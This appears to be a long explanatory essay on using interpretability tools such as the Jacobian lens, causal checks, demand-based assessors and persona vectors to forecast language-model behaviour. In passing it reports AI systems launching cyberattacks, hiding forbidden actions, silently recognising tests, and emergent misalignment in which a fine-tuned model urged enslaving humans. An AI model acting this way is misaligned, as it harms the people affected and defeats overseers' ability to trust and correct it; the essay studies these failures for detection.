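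Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did. The team also wants to predict how training will affect future models' behaviour.

Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, the method that worked for Gemini, may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens in the activations, someone who reads only the text will miss more of it. A linear probe can help only if researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

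### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap's J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, turns the activations at a chosen layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. It does not need labelled examples. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

To build the lens, researchers first measure how a tiny change in the running list at one token would affect the final layer's list at that token and every later one. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.05, the effect is 5. The same change might have an effect of only 1 in a different text. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which in this example would give 3. The result is a table of averages for each layer:

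J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ at or after t.

Here h is the running list, and t and t′ are positions in the text. The effect in a single text depends partly on what that text is about, so averaging across texts leaves the general tendency of an activation to bring up a word.

To read the activations h at some point, researchers multiply them by J and then apply the model's own final steps:

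lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh)).

Here "norm" rescales the list, W turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then look at the tokens with the highest scores.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the final steps directly. This works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the network represents things differently. Another tool, the tuned lens, uses a table trained to match the model's eventual output as closely as possible, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

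In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last layers, it gave the next piece of "crookedly". The model was doing the calculation in the expected order, although none of it appeared in the text. When the instructions did not mention the calculation, these words almost never appeared in the lens output.

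The researchers also tested whether such representations affect the model's output. They asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered, the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the lens's direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Sonnet answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

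The researchers then split the model's own representation of each concept into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers suppressed everything the lens could read, models could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

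The lens therefore shows a small but important part of the computation, and it can miss information that the model uses automatically. For example, Sonnet correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Sonnet had to name the part of speech. *J-Space*, a plain account of the research, reports a similar result for language. After researchers changed Claude's representation of Spanish, it answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French writer, but still continued a passage in good Spanish. Much approximate reasoning may be automatic in this way. A feature for "numbers near 36", like those in Haiku's addition circuit, has no obvious one-word name.

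The basic lens also has technical limits. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT 2* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the method on a much smaller model from 2019. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version shows intermediate steps more reliably. It groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor results.

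For someone trying to predict misbehaviour, the lens is most useful as a source of suspicions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it gave the words "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests it sometimes gave "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations could make the model misbehave in ways it had not before. But the researchers already knew what they had trained the first model to do, which makes a word like "trick" easier to interpret. An outside reviewer, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

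In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in whole sentences and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this tool helped them find cases in which the model had recognised a test without writing that it had. A description can contain false statements and still help the second copy reconstruct the activations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

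### Forecasting from demands and abilities

Researchers can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly without looking inside the model. An average score helps little with this. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that score does not show which problems it will solve, even when one is obviously easy and another very hard.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. A rating of 0 means that the question does not need the ability, and the highest rating is "5 or above". A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved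 might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model rates the questions, following written instructions with examples for each level. The researchers used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave almost 290,000 ratings. They tested 15 language models on the questions and plotted how each model's success changed with the demand on each scale. These curves give each model's abilities in the same units as the demands. By the usual convention in psychological testing, an ability of 3 means someone succeeds about half the time when the demand is 3.

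Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. To make better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a small program called an assessor on the model's past results. It takes a question's 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will be right.

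Separate scales can be better than a single measure of difficulty, as the scale for the amount of work shows. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give the model more chances to make a mistake. An assessor can learn this effect separately from the effect of harder mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues compared their demand-based assessors with two kinds that predicted success from the question's text. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and the other was a fine-tuned language model. The demand-based assessors gave better forecasts overall, and their advantage was greatest out of distribution, on tasks and whole benchmarks they had not been trained on. This may be because the wording of questions changes a lot between benchmarks, while the abilities the questions require change less. But the forecasts may still not be accurate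 enough for a nurse to rely on.

The approach is already practical, since anyone can rate a new question and get a forecast without access to the model's weights. *Scales++* (2025) used GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of these scales to choose smaller sets of questions that make testing cheaper. But a new model still has to take the test before anyone can forecast its results. The method is also limited to questions with right and wrong answers, and would need further scales for behaviours such as refusing a request or cheating.

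Forecasting from difficulty scales probably works least well for failures that do not follow human ideas of difficulty. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 is easy on every scale, so the method would predict success even for a model that gets it wrong. GPT-5 adds numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three digits, which none of the 18 scales measures. Very hard questions could also be a problem, because everything at level 5 or above falls into a single category. Unless researchers extend the ratings, as the open-ended scales allow, that category may not separate the research problems that the best models of late 2026 can solve from those they cannot.

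### When a useful tool stops working

Defenders of theory reply that nobody can tell from such tools when they will stop working. A probe that detects two new jailbreaks may miss a third, and engineers cannot work out from its weights which ones it will miss. Further training may change how the model represents harmful requests, so the probe would need new tests. Engineers cannot train a probe on real examples of a failure that has never happened, and an assessor trained on past answers has the same problem. Winer points out that ARC's planned estimator would not need such examples.

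Some critics also worry about what the field will fail to discover. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that research on internals takes a lot of resources and has to compete with methods that need fewer, so the projects that survive will be those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything. In a comment on DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can plan major breakthroughs around their likely uses. He gives the example of Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before inventing it.

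The pragmatists answer that measured usefulness is a better guide, because researchers easily fool themselves without it. DeepMind's team spent months in 2024 reducing the errors of sparse autoencoders, but could not tell how much the reductions mattered. It learned much more from the test with harmful requests, which contradicted its prediction that autoencoder probes would handle new data better. The example also supports the other side, because even after the test the team could not tell whether the autoencoders were faulty or "harmful intent" was not a combination of a few features. It therefore had little basis for predicting the result of the next test.

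DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. The team recommends checking regularly whether success on the task still matters for the original goal, and testing on different kinds of data. It also thinks some researchers should continue with basic science, and would welcome a complicated theoretical method that demonstrably worked. But it wants results within about ten years, partly because it thinks human-level AI could plausibly arrive in two to five. Rohin Shah, a colleague, argues in the comments on the post that nearly all progress in the world comes from modest improvements.

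For common behaviours, the pragmatists currently have the better case. A shop that wants to know how many emails its model will answer correctly can measure this directly and repeat the measurement every month. Theories do not yet show where a large model's abilities end either. The C-RASP forecasts did poorly for models that researchers only prompted, and ARC could not explain a network with 432 weights.

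This answer is much weaker for very rare failures, because there is almost nothing to measure. If a failure occurs once in a billion conversations, engineers could test a monitor on artificial examples, but the monitor's score would be informative only if the real failure looked similar to those examples inside the model. Engineers would need some understanding of the failure to know whether it does.

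## Whether knowledge of the internals predicts behaviour on new inputs

Understanding how a model works should help people foresee failures they have never observed. Researchers can test this claim by using a model's internals to predict its behaviour on a new kind of input, then checking whether that prediction is more accurate than one made without them. Few studies do this. More often, researchers test an explanation by changing part of the network and checking whether the output changes as expected, using the same kind of input that led to the explanation.

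*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations should also predict future failures. In one of its examples, a translation system could be using a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it could be using gender directly. Repeated experiments can support both explanations. But the two explanations predict different behaviour on unfamiliar sentences, so only tests on such sentences can show which one to act on.

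### Checking that the usual mechanism is in place

A model that reliably solves a task probably does so in much the same way each time, so an answer it reaches another way is more likely to be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict whether individual answers from Llama 3 8B are correct.

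The study used five tasks: finding the name that occurs only once in a sentence, deciding whether a price lies between two limits, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, earlier research had matched a simple algorithm to the network using causal abstraction, a formal test of whether an algorithm describes a network. The study then located the activations that hold the algorithm's intermediate result.

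In the city task, the intermediate result is the country. Suppose the model answers "Japan" for Osaka. The researchers copy the activations that should hold the country into runs on other cities, such as Toulouse and Lima, that they know the model gets right. The score is the share of these runs that now end in "Japan". If the score is high, the model held the country in the usual place, and its answer is probably correct. If it is low, the model probably reached its answer in another way. Calculating the score requires neither the correct answer for Osaka nor any examples of the model's mistakes. But a model that had learned a wrong fact would presumably pass the check, because it would hold the wrong country in the usual place.

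The main baseline is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Confidence and the causal check both rank answers from most to least likely to be correct. A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence did well on familiar inputs. It scored 0.94 on the name task, where the causal check was almost perfect, and 0.81 on the exam questions, where the check scored 0.79.

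The researchers then changed parts of the prompts that should not affect the answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. These are the scores for six of the ten changes:

| Task and change | Confidence | Causal check |
|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Countries: labels in another language | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Countries: both examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.93 |
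| Exam questions: an extra, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The causal check was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows the best of four ways of calculating confidence, which favours the baseline. The causal check also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote rules for picking the answer out of the model's text. Without such rules, it scored only 0.62 on prices in a new currency, about the same as the confidence baseline.

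The check's advantage over confidence grew as the inputs got harder for the model. When both examples in the prompt were cities in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time and both methods scored 0.93. With two cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence became a much worse predictor while the check did not.

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. On familiar price questions, a probe scored 0.96, better than the causal check, but a new currency symbol lowered its score to 0.63. On the name task, rewording the prompt lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Access to the activations was therefore not enough for reliable forecasts, which held up best when the researchers knew which activations the model uses for the task. Even then, some early-layer activations strongly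 affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help on unfamiliar inputs, but the method takes many further runs of the model. It also needs the model's answer, so it shows whether that answer is right instead of forecasting what it will be. A version that needs less computation measures how clearly the activations represent one of the possible intermediate results, and can work before the model has written anything. Its scores on changed inputs ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, sometimes below those for confidence.

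The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, unlike normal use. A check that flags 78% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones would score roughly 0.86. The model was right 91% of the time with the new currency symbol. In 1,000 such answers, the check would flag about 70 of the 90 wrong ones and about 200 right ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.

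The main limitation is that researchers must first know the algorithm. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how models handle the multiple-choice format, and the gain was small.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately used training data that fitted two rules. They trained 270 tiny transformers, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string was properly nested, as in "(())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Both rules have short C-RASP programs, so the existence of a program does not show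 which rule a model will learn.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Sixty-six models accepted every such string, so they were comparing totals, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 judged the strings by the first bracket alone. These models cannot have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Many other models seemed to use the rule for a time early in training, so it may be a leftover that affects only unfamiliar inputs.

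Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each model followed without using the new strings. They looked at how the model's attention heads treat positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, since one such position is enough to break the nesting rule. If a head consistently gave these positions more or less attention than other positions, they guessed that the model checks nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, this guess was right for 96% of the models they flagged, but about a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head.

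Their baseline forecast used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. When they fitted both forecasts on 150 models and tested them on the other 120, the baseline did better, scoring 0.95 against 0.85 for the forecast from the attention pattern, on the same scale as before. But the attention pattern did better when the test models had a combination of settings that was absent from the fitting data. It scored 0.73, while the baseline scored 0.54, close to guessing.

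They found a similar sign in 79 larger models, with about 19 million weights each, that turn statements into questions. The statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one will start the question with "Doesn't". The presence of a head that attends to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, where both rules give the same result, predicted that a model would use the correct rule, with a score of 0.76.

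### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

These heads do not always help carry out the rule they indicate. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected if those heads carried it out. Models with another type, which was just as good a sign of the nesting rule, followed it better, so those heads had been interfering with it. In the question models, removing the pattern made almost no difference.

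A forecast can be useful without a causal explanation. A falling barometer reading, for example, forecasts a storm without causing it. But the reading also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain in perfect weather, and that person needs to know that it measures air pressure to realise that the warning is false. The attention pattern has a similar weakness, since its score dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 for models with new settings, and nobody could have calculated the drop in advance.

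This result does not necessarily conflict with what Huang and colleagues found, because the two studies made different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned, whereas Huang and colleagues studied one model and predicted which of its answers were right. The first kind of prediction requires a population of similar models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known, and a company that has trained one large model does not have 150 similar ones to learn from.

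The bracket experiments also raise a problem for causal tests. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. A researcher who disabled a head, saw no change on familiar data and concluded that the head was unimportant could be badly wrong about new data. Causal analysis can still predict failures correctly. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which researchers used a model's attention patterns to predict a specific error, then confirmed it by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model.

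### Sparser activations on harder inputs

A more modest aim is to detect that an input is difficult or unfamiliar, without predicting what the model will do with it. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for such a sign in the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. They measured how far a few large numbers dominate the list:

concentration = (sum of squares of the largest 10% of activations) / (sum of squares of all activations).

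If ten activations all equal 1, the square of each is 10% of the sum of the squares. If one of them equals 3 instead, its square is 9/18, or 50%, of the sum. Jin and colleagues call a list of activations sparse when the largest square is a high percentage of the sum.

In Qwen2.5 and Llama models, activations became sparser on average as tasks got harder. This happened when mathematics problems were more advanced, multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, background texts were longer, or passages contradicted what the model had learned. For one model, the correlation between sparsity and the five difficulty levels of a mathematics test was above 0.89.

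That figure is a poor guide to any single question, because averaging removes most of the variation between problems. Jin and colleagues accept that the effect is noisy for individual inputs. They tested 10,000 problems with finer difficulty ratings and found a trend extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹¹⁹). In a sample that large, a correlation of only about 0.23 would give that p-value, and would mean that sparsity accounts for about 5% of the variation in difficulty. They did not test whether sparsity predicts wrong answers better than the model's confidence does.

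The evidence linking concentrated activations to unfamiliar inputs, rather than difficult ones, comes mainly from models trained from scratch on an invented network of facts. Only the largest model, with 1.34 billion weights, showed a clear trend. After 2,500 training steps, its top 5% of activations held 29.6% of the total for facts in the training data and 30.1% for the hardest new facts. Over the previous 1,000 steps, the figure for the training facts had fallen by more than this gap of 0.5 percentage points. A single value is therefore little help in judging whether an input is unfamiliar unless it is compared with another from the same model at the same stage of training.

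Jin and colleagues used sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching the examples' sparsity to the question's. This raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method, a difference of seven problems. A bank might benefit more from tracking the daily average sparsity, since a sudden rise could mean that customers had started sending a harder kind of letter.

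### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest on the same question, with much larger models and harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as rewording, new variable names, typing errors or irrelevant details. Their program has to predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

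Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change a problem's numbers and calculate the new answer automatically. The organisers planned 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, the secret problems give about 240 test cases. Strong models sometimes fail when a problem changes slightly. Rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

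The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights, in a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought was right 69% of the time. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is better, but neither is accurate enough to rely on.

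A high winning score might not show that knowledge of the internals predicts behaviour, because the rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics that require no such knowledge. An entry might also do well by learning which models are fragile and which changes usually cause trouble, just as the training settings were enough to forecast most of the bracket models. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and type of change, which would help reveal this. They also leave out cases in which a model is neither clearly robust nor clearly fragile, so the task is easier than it would be in practice.

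Entries for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December, according to the schedule on the competition's website. As of early December, the organisers do not appear to have published any results.

### Forecasting what further training will do

Training can also change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the training data. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations that didn't involve code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Someone who had read the training data would have expected insecure code, but probably not the misbehaviour in other conversations.

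In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of emergent misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters, because it suggests the outcome does not depend on small details of the schedule.

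The misbehaviour appears much more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training by using its activations on that question from before the training. But a predictor of this kind normally has to learn from the scores of models that have already had the training, so it would not by itself have revealed the problem the first time. Zhang and colleagues also found that training shifted the activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions in partly the same directions, which may be how narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions.

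Persona vectors are an attempt to use such directions before training begins. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers collect responses that show a trait, such as malice, and responses that do not. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v that represents the trait. For each training example, they can then calculate

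projection difference = (h(example) − h(model)) · v / |v|,

where h(example) is the list of activations for the response in the training data and h(model) is the one for the untrained model's own behaviour. Suppose there are only two activations and v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If h(example) is (2, 1) and h(model) is (1, 0), the difference is (1, 1) and the result is 7/5, or 1.4. A large positive value means that the example would pull the model towards the trait.

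A firm could use the projection difference to screen its manuals before training and remove the examples with the highest values. The baseline without internals is a language model that reads the data for harmful content, and the projection difference can flag examples that this baseline misses. This matters for data such as insecure code, which contains nothing that looks like malice towards people. The firm still has to choose in advance which traits to check, and a vector for malice would not show that the model was about to start giving out customers' addresses.

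The forecast also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as training changes the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption for one open model, OLMo-3-7B. Vectors for four traits, taken from early stages of pretraining, still strengthened the same traits when added to the activations of the finished assistant, although the directions changed somewhat during pretraining before settling. These experiments do not test whether scores calculated from a dataset forecast the size of the change that the dataset will cause.

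### Which forecasts have evidence behind them

Among the five prediction targets, the result on a single input has the strongest evidence, at least in the limited sense of telling right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-weight model released in 2024. The tasks had short answers and partly known algorithms, and the researchers discarded outputs they could not classify as right or wrong.

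The evidence that internals predict which rule a model will apply to a new kind of input comes from networks with at most 19 million weights and from experiments in which the researchers had designed both candidate rules. There is some support for forecasts of where misalignment will appear after training and for the stability of trait directions, but most of it came after researchers already knew what to look for. None of these studies estimates the chance of a rare event, and balanced test sets could not reveal it. The studies also do not show that reading the internals improves on the forecasts of average performance that sampling already provides.

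The bank's case differs from all of these settings because nobody has an algorithm for answering lawyers' letters, a short list of rules the model might be following, or a set of similar models whose answers to such letters are already known.

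## Whether an explanation is true of the model, and what can be proved

Huang and colleagues could predict which of Llama's answers were wrong because earlier researchers had matched an algorithm to the network. If the match had been false, they would have looked for the country in activations that the model does not use to represent it. Several recent studies show that false matches can pass the usual tests, and a few groups are now trying to prove statements about networks instead.

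### Swapping a value in a three-number sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed the test behind much of this research in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, basing the test on a theory called causal abstraction. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might follow and guess which activations hold each of its intermediate results. They then change an intermediate result in the algorithm, make the same change to the matching activations in the network, and compare the outputs.

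Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. For (1, 2, 3), the algorithm's intermediate result is 3 and its output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), the intermediate result is 9. If we replace the intermediate result for (1, 2, 3) with this 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same change in the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activations that should hold the intermediate result, and copy them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that these activations don't affect the answer. An output of 9 would suggest that they hold only the first number, and 15 would suggest that they already hold the total of all three.

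A single success could be luck. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if

algorithm(a, with the intermediate result from a′) = network(a, with the activations from a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′, and if the same is true of the activations that hold the third number. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps in which the two outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

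The test can tell networks apart. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how one sentence follows from another, using examples generated by a known logical procedure. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the procedure. A network of an older design was right 46% of the time and showed no sign of following it.

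Partial matches like BERT's are hard to use for prediction, because the share alone does not show which inputs the algorithm fails to describe. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, adding three numbers from 1 to 10. Each candidate algorithm either adds a particular pair of the numbers first or adds all three at once. The paper proposes combining several algorithms that each describe the network only partly.

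### Maps that can fit anything

Networks often spread one value over many neurons, so swapping a few neurons may not swap the value. Researchers therefore re-express the activations with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap part of the result and then convert it back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some entries replaced by those of φ(h′)).

Here h is the list of activations from the first run and h′ the list from the second. A training procedure adjusts φ until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

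Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without some such limit. Under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each possible output results from some setting of each layer's activations. Roughly, the first assumption lets a flexible enough map recover the whole input from the activations, and the second lets it choose activations that give whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore do the calculation that researchers attribute to the network.

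Training can find such maps in practice. In one experiment, language models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm being matched to the models first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, by contrast, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

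Philosophers met a similar problem decades ago, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping matches its states to the program's, far too many systems count as running far too many programs. Many philosophers concluded that the criteria for running a program had to be stricter. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of mappings is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

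Some evidence supports this approach. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, the match was poor, whereas a map that had captured the network's method should work for any names. Huang and colleagues used matches that helped predict mistakes on new kinds of prompts, which would be unlikely if the matches had merely fitted their training data. But the approach has a drawback for forecasters, because if we accept an explanation only after it succeeds on new inputs, we cannot use that test to know in advance that it will.

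### A spurious carry

The other common response is to allow only linear maps. In November, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is not enough. Its main example is a rule that English does not have, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man is" and "the woman are".

Suppose a layer has two activations, g and n. g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. A linear map can re-express g and n as g + n and g without losing information. For the man, g + n is −2, and for the woman it is 0. If we copy the woman's 0 into the man's run and leave g at −1, n has to become 1, so the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, but this apparent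 effect comes only from the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction changes the output. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation.

The rule about gender was implausible, so they also tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B represents the carry when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change 91 to 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a two-dimensional part of the activations that controlled the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left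 it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is not conclusive. However, they could also make swapping the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no arithmetical sense. Wen and colleagues' account of carrying in Qwen3-4B is better supported, because it also fits the pattern of the model's mistakes, and there is no reason to expect that of a parasite feature.

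*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding change, their agreement may not show where the network represents each variable.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time. They found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If each spot has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, testing 10,000 spots will give about 500 false findings.

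*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision can look just as plausible after someone randomises the classifier's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and searches for circuits find circuits in random networks. The paper's own demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. A probe on the activations predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. This network had learned nothing about opinions, but its activations still depended on the words in the input, so a probe could pick up words such as "dreadful".

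If a method finds explanations even when there is nothing to explain, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence. Ordinary statistical corrections remove some of these false findings. They don't help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

A more basic problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and it has six parts. The first part copies x₂, and the second and third copy x₁. The fourth and fifth give 1 if the inputs differ, and the sixth always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals x₂.

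The first part alone reproduces this output. The second and fourth parts together also reproduce it, by a different method. For example, if x₁ is 1 and the inputs differ, x₂ must be 0. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, but both are misleading about what happens when a part fails. The first circuit leaves out the second part, as if the network did not need it, but without that part the network would be wrong whenever x₁ is 1.

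Rival explanations can also disagree on new inputs, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then

risk(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer derived from e),

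where D measures the difference between two answers. The questions can include what would happen if someone changed an activation, which helps to tell rival explanations apart. If several explanations still have the same risk, researchers should report all of them.

They should also compare each finding with what the same method finds in a suitable alternative, such as a network with random or only partly trained weights. Suppose a probe detects positive reviews with 80% accuracy in a trained network and with 68% to 74% accuracy in 20 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would beat all 20 copies with a probability of 1/21, or just under 5%. But we can credit training with only 6 to 12 percentage points of the accuracy, not the full 30 by which the probe beats guessing.

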